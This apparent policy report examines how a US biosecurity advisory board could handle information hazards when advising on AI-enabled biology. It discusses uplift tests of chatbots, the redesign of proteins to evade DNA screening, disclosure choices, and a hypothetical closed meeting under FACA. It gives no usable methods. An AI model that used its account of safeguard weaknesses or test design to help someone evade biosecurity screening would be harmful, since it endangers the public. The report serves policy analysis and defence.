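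The plaintiffs had also asked Young to make the department take the report off its website and to set aside its transfer to the EPA. The judge did neither, and the department said it was pleased that it could keep using the report. But when the EPA repealed its finding on February 12, it relied on legal arguments and stated in a footnote that it would not rely on the working group or its report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters", according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. The court's ruling and the strong scientific opposition probably both contributed to the EPA's decision not to rely on the report, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief* (2026). The critics included the National Academies, which had published a 135-page assessment reaching the opposite conclusion about the science.

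## What advice on AI-enabled biology would reveal

The biosecurity board has had an assignment on AI-enabled biology since its hour-long online meeting on November 21, 2024. NIH (2024) scheduled 15 minutes on the agenda for officials to present the task and another 15 for members to discuss it and plan their next steps. How much the board's advice could help an attacker depends mostly on how specific it is.

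### The 2024 task and what became of it

The government wanted strategies for finding and reducing the risks of "in silico" research, which scientists do entirely on computers, and of biological AI models and datasets. The full task, which NIH has posted, puts most weight on work that could directly enable someone to design a pathogen with pandemic potential or a new toxin. It lists seven subjects for the board to explore, including:

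- criteria for weighing the benefits of published computational research against its information hazards
- tests of whether AI models can and will help with "specific dual-use biology tasks"
- safeguards for models already in use, such as checks on who the customers are
- "structured access", in which a developer hosts a risky model or dataset and controls who can use it

The board could cover much of this in general terms. For example, members can recommend customer checks without describing a dangerous experiment. Tests are harder to discuss that way, because nobody can judge how good a test is without looking at the tasks it includes for people or models.

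By January 2025 the board had a 12-member working group, co-chaired by Rachel Levinson and the science policy consultant Sarah Carter. NIH's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025) lists two computer scientists, an ethicist who studies computing, and the head of AI work at a coalition that funds vaccines. The group therefore had the AI expertise that the board itself seems to lack. Of the group's members, only Levinson and the biomedical engineer Karmella Haynes were among the board's five voting members in September 2026. NIH still listed the task as current then, but it listed no report on the subject and no board meeting after the one in November 2024.

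Officials had framed the task to fit the May 2024 policy on dual-use research, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, the White House ordered its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. The National Academies workshop on sharing computational biology took place on April 3 and 4, a month before the order, so the speakers were discussing a policy that was still due to take effect, although the published proceedings call it rescinded.

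The replacement policy came almost eleven months late. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 28, 2026. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. The policy applies if a scientist proposes to build such an agent from a computer design. But the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does not prohibit designing the agent on a computer unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. This distinction is odd because the policy also counts an information hazard among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund, and purely computational work produces only information.

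The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor advances that combine AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described the group as a new oversight body, but the policy gives it no power to stop anything. The group does not have to hold public meetings or publish its findings, and FACA will not apply if all its members are federal employees. It could therefore discuss a dangerous model in detail without the board's legal difficulties. But it may have few specialists to draw on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing three former officials, reported in August that at times nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity.

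The policy also creates a single body to review proposals that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. Its members will be "officials and subject matter experts", and it must report publicly each year without compromising national security or confidential business information. If some of the experts come from outside the government and vote on joint recommendations, the body could count as an advisory committee under FACA.

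### Six levels of detail

The table ranks the information that advice on AI-enabled biology might disclose, from least to most specific. It uses Bostrom's distinction between idea, attention and data hazards.

| What the advice discloses | Main hazard | Who could gain most |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help with some type of biological harm | Idea | Someone who had not considered it |
| Which kind of model can help | Idea and attention | A trained person choosing among tools |
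| How a named model scored on a test | Attention | A novice choosing a chatbot |
| The test's questions or tasks | Data | Someone who wants a checklist, or a developer who wants a better score |
| A weakness in a safeguard | Attention and data | Anyone who can use it before someone fixes it |
| A usable design or method | Data | Someone with laboratory skills and equipment |

More specific information is usually more dangerous, but it can also be more useful to defenders. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and four colleagues, including Gigi Gronvall, argued that biosecurity was poorly suited to controlling information, which was becoming a greater concern than physical materials. They advised anticipating the hazard before starting the work, estimating how much the results would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and disclosing the results in the way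 that most disadvantages the malicious ones.

By that standard, a committee might reasonably announce a specific weakness that defenders can fix within a week but withhold a vaguer danger that only an attacker could act on.

### What kinds of model can do

The government has already published a good deal at the two least specific levels. The board's task and the July 2026 policy both list properties that would make an engineered pathogen more dangerous. The Federal Register's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for public comment, lists the types of model that officials worry about, such as protein design tools and automated laboratories. If the board repeated these lists in an open meeting, it would tell an attacker almost nothing new. Ranking the items would be riskier because it could create an attention hazard.

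The most authoritative public assessment is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Its co-chair, Lynda Stuart, summarized it at the April 2025 workshop, as recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025). She said AI tools were already very good at designing molecules, a fairly simple task with plenty of training data, but still lacked the data to make a highly transmissible virus. Gronvall agreed that scientists still knew too little about viruses to predict or produce a new lethal one reliably.

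The fact that data are the obstacle is too general to help an attacker much, but it gives defenders a practical idea. Some researchers now want to restrict access to the most dangerous kinds of biological data so that nobody can train a model on them.

Statements about what AI cannot do also go out of date quickly. In a September 2025 preprint, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using genome language models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. These models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

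The preprint does not contradict Stuart's summary. The team started from a small, well-studied virus that cannot infect people, and the model's developers had left viruses of humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. But advice from the board in the spring of 2025 that AI could not design a whole working virus would have been wrong by the fall. Advice at this level has to be more specific about which viruses and models it covers.

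### How a named model scored

AI companies regularly publish test results for their own models in "system cards", the reports on abilities and safety that accompany a new model. For the May 2025 card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model gave a dangerous level of help, and released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

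An attacker who read the Opus 4 card would learn that the model was useful for planning when its safeguards were off, but would not get a plan. Public versions had the safeguards on. The hazard is mostly that the card draws attackers' attention to the model, a risk the company had already accepted. Quoting the same score in an open meeting would add little except the board's authority. Disclosing a score that only the government knew would give attackers new information, especially if it showed that one company's model was much more helpful than the rest.

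Scores on written plans may not reveal much about what people can do in a lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in the largest public trial of its kind. The trial gave 153 people with little or no lab experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Everyone had internet access, but a randomly chosen half could also use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while all known AI tools were blocked for the rest. The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

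The participants attempted five tasks that together modeled how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus not known to cause disease. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

Hong and colleagues also found signs that the chatbots helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They were more likely to get through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the results after the fact, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a modest handicap, to 2.62, a substantial benefit.

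The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks. A board that cited the trial as proof that chatbots are harmless would misread it. The models tested are also more than a year old now, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating the results as a worst case even for models of that time.

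By contrast, a study by the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio found that novices with AI were four times as accurate on tasks such as troubleshooting virology procedures, and in some areas they beat trained experts, according to the technology site Stuff. Both results can be right, because finding the mistake in a written procedure is different from carrying the procedure out. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

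Hong and colleagues let people switch freely among the three companies' models and reported the results for the whole group. Policymakers could learn roughly how much AI helped, but an attacker could not tell from the success rates which chatbot to pick. The board could ask for evidence in the same form, but it would then lack the individual scores that officials need when deciding what to do about one company's model.

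### The test itself

A test becomes more hazardous to publish as it gets closer to the real task. The questions show what experts think an attacker would need to know, and an answer key supplies some of it. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data for later models, which can then score well without being more capable.

SecureBio and its collaborators faced this problem with the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. They published the scores in April 2025 but kept the full set of questions private. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. Outsiders could see that a model had outscored most of the experts, but they had to trust that the questions were relevant and the answers correct.

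Hong and colleagues disclosed more, including a description of each laboratory task, the standards for passing, and how many people in each group completed each step. Other scientists can use these details to criticize or repeat the trial, but someone planning harm could also use them to see where novices tend to fail and where a chatbot makes a difference. The underlying techniques, however, are standard ones that students learn.

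An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorized publication. The federal biosecurity board had faced a similar question over the H5N1 papers, but FACA does not cover a private research group's advisers. They could weigh the details in private, and the public had no right to see their reasons. The advisory board included a representative from each of two funders of the trial, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an interest in how the results looked.

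The board could discuss much of a test's design in public without seeing the questions. It could ask, for example, how many people took part, what the comparison group had access to, whether the graders knew who had used AI, and what score would count as dangerous. The low completion rates in the 2025 trial are a good reason to ask about the number of participants. The board could not as easily discuss in public whether the tasks resemble a real attack, because members would have to describe the attack to explain their answer.

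### Publishing a weakness and restricting the data

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a weakness in a safeguard without giving everyone the means to exploit it. Their study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous proteins and pathogens. The study examined whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognized it.

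Researchers used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the altered versions. The researchers did all of this on computers, so they did not establish how many of the altered proteins would still have been harmful, but they used other software to predict which ones were most likely to work.

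Before publishing, the researchers worked privately with the makers of the screening software, who developed and installed improvements. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to keep their function. Security researchers often disclose software flaws in the same order, so that many vulnerable systems have already been fixed by the time attackers read about a flaw.

Some of the data remained hazardous after the repair, because the altered sequences could help someone look for the remaining 3%. The article describes the method and results in general terms. The team put sensitive data and code under what Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* calls a tiered access system, run by the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Researchers who want the restricted material must identify themselves and explain how they will use it, and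 reviewers decide whether to grant access. The conditions are strictest for the most hazardous material.

The H5N1 redaction plan of 2011 failed partly because nobody had built a system like this. IBBIS also has an easier job than the World Health Organization would have had, because few people need the altered protein sequences, and most of those people work for screening companies or study biosecurity.

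At the April workshop, six months before the study came out, journal editors described a much less orderly process. Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* said that sharing code was nearly universal in the field. Valda Vinson of *Science* said that editors make exceptions for biosecurity case by case, usually after consulting several experts, and that journals had no "good general solution". Tiered access provides a solution for some papers, provided that a trusted organization is willing to keep reviewing requests for years.

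Stuart raised a more basic objection to withholding any part of a model or its data. Restrictions make the work less useful for good purposes, such as developing treatments, while a determined attacker may be able to retrain the model on other data. The objection is strongest where substitute data are easy to find. It is weaker for Wittmann's system, because recreating the restricted material would mean repeating much of the project.

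A disclosed weakness also matters more when some DNA companies have not installed the improved screening software. The Biden administration had issued a policy to make screening more widespread, and President Trump ordered a revised version by August 2025, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a year later that it had still not appeared. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, Nextgov reported. The board could make the same recommendation in public and cite the *Science* article as evidence, without needing to know which sequences got through.

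The case for withholding is strongest for the most specific information, such as a working design or method, but secrecy can still conceal a mistake. In one case that Lewis and colleagues examined, scientists at California's health department reported in 2013 what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did work. The danger was smaller than it had first appeared, and restricting the sequence had left fewer people able to find that out. If the board advised the government to suppress an AI-generated design, it would be wise to make sure that a second team could examine it.

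### The comparison with cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a different kind of dangerous knowledge in a joint statement that both companies published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to Anthropic's version (2026), which fills less than a page, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. It does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are also withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

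Anthropic disclosed much more in July than the companies did in December. That month, Anthropic published details of two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected systems in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people depend on.

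Even the short December statement confirms that there is something to find, which may encourage other laboratories to look for it. It also narrows the search, because the companies wrote that the government's newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. They had a good reason to include that detail, since it lets organizations start moving to the newer standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

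Such a convenient replacement is seldom available in biology. If a company announced that its model had found a way to make a virus evade existing vaccines, and withheld everything else, rival researchers would learn that it was possible, but health officials would need the withheld details to know which vaccine to improve. A weakness in DNA screening is more like the cryptography case, because the people who run the screening software can update it.

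Saying little also caused confusion. On December 2 the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin owners also could not tell from the companies' statement whether the mathematics behind their signatures was safe. A biosecurity warning with as little detail could confuse hospitals and laboratories in the same way.

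The companies consulted the government about what to disclose and when, but outsiders had no part in that decision. Cryptographers can check such claims without learning the method. A company could prove the weakness was real by breaking a test message that someone else had encrypted, although this would reveal the algorithm. There is no safe equivalent for a claim that an AI model can design a more dangerous virus, because the most convincing proof would be to make the virus.

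## An AI briefing taken through the rules

Suppose that on February 1, 2027, an AI company tells the Health Department that an unreleased model does well on a worrying class of biological tasks. In the company's tests, people with basic laboratory training used the model to solve problems that normally need an expert. The company hopes to release it in June. The department asks the board what limits to recommend, and NIH plans a meeting for March 9.

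The example assumes that the board has a valid charter and enough members, some with security clearances, which was far from certain in late 2026. The department cannot license or ban an AI model, so it could only pass the board's advice to the company as a request.

### What the members receive

The company has written a 60-page report that gives the model's scores, the test questions and sample answers, and describes several weaknesses in the safeguards. The department first has to decide how much of this to give the board, because everything the members receive becomes a committee record that outsiders can request.

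NIH staff could read the full report at the company's office and ask for an eight-page summary for the members. The summary would explain how the company ran the tests, how many people took part, how they scored with and without the model, and what kinds of weakness remain. It would leave out the questions and answers. The department would promise in writing to keep the summary confidential, and that promise would help it invoke exemption (4), which covers confidential business information.

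The members would, however, depend on a summary by the party with the most at stake. NIH should therefore have someone independent, such as the Commerce Department's AI testers, compare the summary with the full report. The public knows nothing at this stage.

### The wording of the notice

Under the seven-day minimum in force since December 2025, NIH must publish the notice by March 2. A careless draft would name the company, the model and the type of virus involved, and so give an attacker most of what the closed session was meant to protect. A better draft might read:

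> The board will discuss limits on access to general-purpose AI models that can assist with laboratory biology. It will meet in closed session from 1:00 to 3:00 p.m. to review test results that a developer submitted in confidence (exemption 4), and from 3:15 to 3:45 p.m. to receive classified information (exemption 1).

The public learns from this that some developer has given the government unpublished test results on biology, and that the government has relevant secrets of its own.

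Even the better draft might not hide the company's identity. Only a few companies make models this capable, and a reporter could call all of them in a morning. As of September 2026, NIH had listed no board meeting since November 2024, so a sudden one on AI with two closed sessions would also attract attention. Vaguer wording would not help much, because the notice would still include the date and the exemptions.

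NIH could reduce this problem by holding regular meetings with AI on the agenda each time, so that one closed afternoon would stand out less. But it could not schedule closed sessions just to hide the real ones, because the rules allow a closed session only if exempt matters are likely to come up.

### The grounds for closure

Exemption (4) fits the company's results fairly well. Even a finding of danger is arguably "commercial" here, because the results affect when the company can sell the model and to whom, and competitors could learn a good deal from them about an unreleased product. Exemption (1) covers the half hour of intelligence. Exemption (9)(B) would be a poor choice because the department only plans to make a request, and the company that would receive it already knows what the model can do.

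NIH would have no exemption for the results if a university team, rather than the company, had built the model and planned to post it online for anyone to download. The team would have nothing to sell, and the government could not classify the results because it would not own them. The board would have to keep its discussion general, or NIH would have to consult experts one at a time. The danger might well be greater than in the company's case, since nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

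The company could also accidentally remove the ground for closing the discussion. If it published its scores on March 5, they would no longer be confidential, and the board would have to discuss them in public. NIH could still close the discussion of unpublished weaknesses in the safeguards.

### The open morning

From 9:00 to noon the board debates what limits are possible and what would justify them. It could ask a developer to delay a release, block certain requests for everyone, allow only verified scientists to use the advanced biology functions, or wait for outside testers to check the safeguards. The public hears the arguments for each option and can send in written comments.

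Companies already discuss such limits publicly. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company added that protein design and other research biology capabilities were not generally available in its most capable model. The board could do as the announcement did and name a type of ability and a restriction on it without explaining how anyone might misuse it.

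The board would get the most out of the morning if it agreed on a rule before seeing the company's results. Raj Panjabi's *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) describes how this worked in an outbreak. In 2023, H5N1 infected a father and daughter in a Cambodian village, and the daughter died. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the President immediately. Panjabi said to wait, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the signal to act, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases. He argues that AI needs similar triggers, each paired with a specific action.

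The board's rule might be that a developer should restrict advanced biology functions to verified users if two conditions are met: people with basic training solve at least half as many expert-level problems with the model as experts do without it, and outside testers can get past its safeguards within a week. These figures are only illustrative. Scientists could argue in public about whether they are too strict or too lax without having to mention a particular model. That would narrow the afternoon's question to whether this model meets both conditions.

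### The closed afternoon

At 1:00 p.m. NIH ends the public webcast and the company presents its summary. The members ask who took part in the tests, whether the safeguards were on, and which problems people still could not solve. The company's staff then leave, and an outside tester gives a second opinion before the members deliberate. NIH has already checked that no member works for a competitor. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential data without authority, and it covers the members because they are special government employees.

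The hardest moment could come when a member, a virologist, notices that a published technique would overcome one of the problems the test participants could not solve. This observation might be the most dangerous thing anyone says at the meeting, but it is not the company's information, so exemption (4) does not protect it on its own. NIH could argue that the members cannot sensibly discuss it apart from the test results. If an authorized official had decided in advance to classify analyses of this kind, the virologist could save the point for the classified session.

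In that session, intelligence officers tell the cleared members whether any known group has shown interest in using AI this way. The board records any conclusions that depend on the briefing in a classified annex. In 2012, the public findings left out how much that year's briefing had influenced the members. To avoid repeating that problem, the board could state publicly whether its recommendation would be the same without the annex.

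The charter allows the board to vote on a recommendation in a lawfully closed meeting. But NIH could reopen the meeting at 4:00 p.m. and have the members vote in public on a text with no confidential details. The public would then see how each member voted, which the official 2012 documents did not show.

### The recommendation and the minutes

If the model meets both conditions, the board might recommend that its developer limit the advanced biology functions to verified users until outside testers confirm that the safeguards work. The board can give most of its reasons by citing the rule it adopted that morning. The public learns that at least one unreleased model meets both conditions, which is itself an information hazard, but doesn't learn which tasks the model does well or how to get past the safeguards.

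This would not work if the right advice depended on a secret detail. Suppose nearly all the danger comes from the model's help with one procedure that looks routine. The best limit would block help with only that procedure, but publishing this advice would direct attackers to it. If the board instead recommended a ban on all advanced virology questions, it would obstruct many legitimate scientists, and the board could not explain in its published reasons why the ban had to be so broad.

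The board could publish advice to block "one further class of request, which the department has identified to the developer". Outsiders could not judge whether that was wise, but the advice could still work, because the one organization that has to act on it already knows which class is meant. This is an advantage over the H5N1 case, in which the board had to convince journal editors and scientists around the world. That advantage disappears if the advice is meant for every developer, since the others have not seen the evidence.

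The chair must certify the minutes by June 7. NIH should keep the open, closed and classified parts in separate documents, so staff can release the open part without editing the other two. It should also publish the recommendation right away. According to NSABB, the minutes of the board's January 2023 meeting took 88 days to certify, just inside the 90-day limit. With a similar delay here, the minutes would come out around the time the company planned to release the model.

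The charter also requires an annual report on closed meetings, with the members' names, meeting dates and places, and a summary of the board's activities and recommendations. This is more than FACA requires, though the charter does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

### The FOIA request

In September 2027, three months after the company releases the model, a reporter asks for every document about the closed sessions. NIH would have to consider each one separately:

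- **The company's summary.** NIH releases any scores the company has since published and may withhold the rest under FOIA's exemption 4. It first gives the company a chance to object.
- **The closed minutes.** NIH removes the company's confidential information and releases the rest, including the names of those present.
- **The classified annex.** NIH withholds it under exemption 1, although the reporter already knows that it exists.
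- **The virologist's analysis.** If she sent it to the other members and nobody classified it, NIH may have no exemption that fits. The Justice Department concluded in 1988 that exemption 5, on internal deliberation, generally does not cover papers that advisory committees prepare.

Even the company's summary becomes harder to withhold over time. Since 2016, FOIA has allowed an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably expects disclosure to harm an interest protected by an exemption, or if another law forbids disclosure. Exemption 4 protects commercial interests. After two or three newer models are out, the old results may be worth little to a competitor, but a weakness they describe could still help an attacker if the company has not fixed it.

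The table shows what people could say in each setting if NIH followed this plan.

| Subject | Open session | Closed session, exemption (4) | Classified session, exemption (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the meeting | A developer has submitted test results | The company, the model and its release date | Intelligence that makes the question urgent |
| What the model can do | The broad class of task, and published results for other models | The scores, and the kinds of problem people still could not solve | Results of government tests that officials have classified |
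| Safeguards | What types exist and how well they should work | Unfixed weaknesses in this model | Attempts to get past them that intelligence agencies know about |
| Possible attackers | General types, such as novices or trained scientists | Misuse the company has seen on its own service | Particular groups and their plans |
| Members' own analysis of a route to harm | Nothing specific | Only if they cannot separate it from the company's information | Yes, if an authorized official has classified it |
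| Limits | The options, the rule and the final vote | Whether this model meets the rule, and any limit that would expose a weakness | Limits that depend on intelligence |

### The case for open sessions

People who want more openness have mostly objected to a different body, the Health Department panel that reviewed risky virus experiments under the 2017 framework. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for transparency, complained in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the panel deliberated in secret and hardly anyone outside knew who its members were. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee that oversees health policy, called for changes that would "engender public trust", according to Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers*.

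Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, was more concerned about accountability. In his comments to the board, published in NIH's *Written Public Comments* (2022), he asked for a single independent agency that neither performs nor funds the research it oversees. By that standard, NIH is a poor choice to manage a review of its own grantees, though it has less at stake in an AI company's product.

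Openness also lets outsiders correct mistakes, though in the March 9 example they could do this much better for some subjects than for others. Scientists who hear how the company designed its tests could point out flaws such as too few participants or a weak comparison group. Publishing the scores would help them less, since they could not check the numbers without access to the unreleased model. An accountability group needs to know who advised the board, what interests those advisers had, and how the members voted. It can learn all of this without seeing the test questions.

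Open meetings can also lower the quality of advice. In another 2022 comment to the board, Nariyoshi Shinomiya of Japan's National Defense Medical College said his research group thought the board's discussion rested on "a somewhat vague sense or philosophy" and wanted the board to look at the matter as concretely as possible. The members may have had other reasons for staying general, but a public meeting gives people worried about information hazards a strong reason to avoid examples.

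### The case for closed sessions

The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure is permanent. The government can publish a transcript a year late, but it cannot take back a method once people have learned it. Osterholm made this argument about the H5N1 papers, and Steph Guerra of the research organization RAND makes a similar one about data. Guerra told Owens that biology needs "tiered systems of access" so that only legitimate scientists get the datasets most open to misuse. Guerra was not discussing advisory committees, and also wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases.

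Secrecy can also do permanent harm. If the members misjudge the safeguards on March 9 and the company releases the model in June, a critic who could have caught the mistake may learn of it too late. The argument from permanence is therefore strongest for details that would help an attacker and add little to a critic's case, such as the test questions. It is much weaker for the size of the study or the members' reasons.

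The other argument for closing the meeting is that companies will be franker in private. The company in the example came forward voluntarily, and if it expected to describe its failures on a webcast, it might send a lawyer to repeat its public statements instead. Candor alone is not a legal ground for closing a meeting, but exemption (4) often allows closure when the evidence is a company's own.

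Panjabi doubts that the government should depend on what companies volunteer. On October 6, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objected that the accord largely lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release.

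If Congress required such tests, the government would have less need to offer companies privacy in return for evidence. Until then, the argument for private testimony has some force, but privacy does not guarantee frankness. A company that wants to sell its model in June has a strong incentive to emphasize the reassuring results, and in a closed session only the people in the room can challenge it. NIH should therefore invite an outside tester to the afternoon session.

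### The board's 2023 recommendations and split sessions

The board took a middle position in its own review of oversight policy. On January 27, 2023, it debated draft recommendations for two and a quarter hours in an open online meeting, and the 12 members present unanimously accepted them with changes.

The fifth recommendation concerned the department's secret review panel. NSABB (2023), in the slides for the meeting, found that the panel's procedures properly protected sensitive personal and company information and helped reviewers speak openly, but that the public needed to see more to trust the process. It recommended "sharing a summary of key determinants" behind decisions to fund experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The reviewers could continue to deliberate in private if the government published the main reasons for the outcome.

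During the debate, a speaker whom the minutes do not name said that some people wrongly thought the government made these decisions in secret, probably because it announced them afterward and withheld names. That impression was partly right, since the panel did meet in private. But the government could have addressed both suggested causes without publishing technical details, since neither involved them. Alex John London, an ethicist on the board, also asked for clear, public rules and processes.

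Two other recommendations are relevant to the AI example. The board thought that scientists could responsibly communicate most dual-use research if they identified the problem early and considered when, where and how to publish. It advised against reviewing purely computational work for dual-use concerns "at this time", although it wanted institutions to watch the risks. The government asked the board to study that kind of work 22 months later.

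The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also wanted more transparency in the reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. A group of senior scientists and public health experts, including three from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the board's draft but wanted it to go further. Their letter, the center's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023), asked for public access to assessments of risks and benefits and to dissenting views. At the January meeting, Inglesby, who then directed the center, repeated his support for a transparent decision process.

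For the March 9 meeting, a split session with published reasons seems better than either alternative. The public can criticize the rule in the open morning, and the closed afternoon protects the details that would help an attacker. But outsiders must still trust the board to describe its secret reasons fairly. The members who lose the vote are best placed to notice a misleading summary, so the board should let them write their own reasons and publish both accounts on the same day, unlike in 2012, when the minority's arguments came out later than the majority's. Splitting the session would not help with the university model, because there would be no ground for closing the second half.

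### Proposals for new bodies

Recent proposals in Congress would mostly give the power to make biosecurity decisions to an agency or board, rather than create another committee like the NSABB. This affects how FACA applies, because the Act covers groups that advise the government, not those that make decisions.

In March 2025 Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would make binding decisions on federal funding for high-risk research, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 1864 (119th) Bill Overview*, a summary of the House version. FACA would therefore probably not cover its funding decisions. The Sunshine Act might, but only if the President appointed most of the members with the Senate's consent. That law has stricter procedures than FACA for closing a meeting but the same exemptions,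 so dangerous university research would be no easier to discuss in private.

Paul's committee sent the bill to the full Senate without changes in September 2025. Critics in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) pointed out that only one of the nine reviewers would have a biosafety background. They also thought the bill focused on physical materials such as pathogens and samples, even though some experiments now happen on laptops. A board designed that way would be poorly suited to the March 9 question.

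Other proposals would create a dedicated agency. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (January 2025), from the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University, describes one. Later that year, a national commission on biotechnology, whose 11 members included four sitting members of Congress, unanimously recommended a consolidated body for biosecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) also argues for a new agency. According to that paper, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would take a first step by having the White House look for gaps in the current system and plan how to combine responsibilities.

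A new agency's own employees could discuss the company's results without following FACA. But many of the people who understand advanced models and dangerous viruses work elsewhere, so the agency would probably also need panels of outside scientists. FACA would cover those panels unless Congress exempted them.

Two AI bills would have officials deal with companies directly. The first would put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. A House committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the House Science Committee's draft text (2026), companies could voluntarily agree to classified and unclassified evaluations of their models, including for biological threats. NIH could then present any classified results to cleared board members.

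The second is the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government restrict an advanced model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive each order and a report every six months on how officials were using the power (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. These checks would provide some accountability without a public meeting, and NIH could do something similar by sending the full minutes of closed board sessions to the relevant committees of Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

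Congress is also considering a traditional advisory group. A Senate bill on biological datasets would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for certain datasets after receiving the group's recommendations. If the group included outsiders, FACA would apply by default, and the group would face the same problem as the board whenever it wanted to discuss why a particular dataset was dangerous.

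From October 22 to November 22, 2026, the Health Department took applications for the National Biodefense Science Board, an existing committee that closed its discussions of a medical countermeasures plan in 2012. According to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026), a notice from the department's preparedness office, the board has 13 voting members, including four from the drug, biotechnology and device industries and four from universities. Members are unpaid and must attend at least two public meetings a year. The board advises on threats arising from advances in biology, so the department could ask it about the company's model instead. But FACA governs the board too, so the department would need the same exemptions to close the afternoon session.
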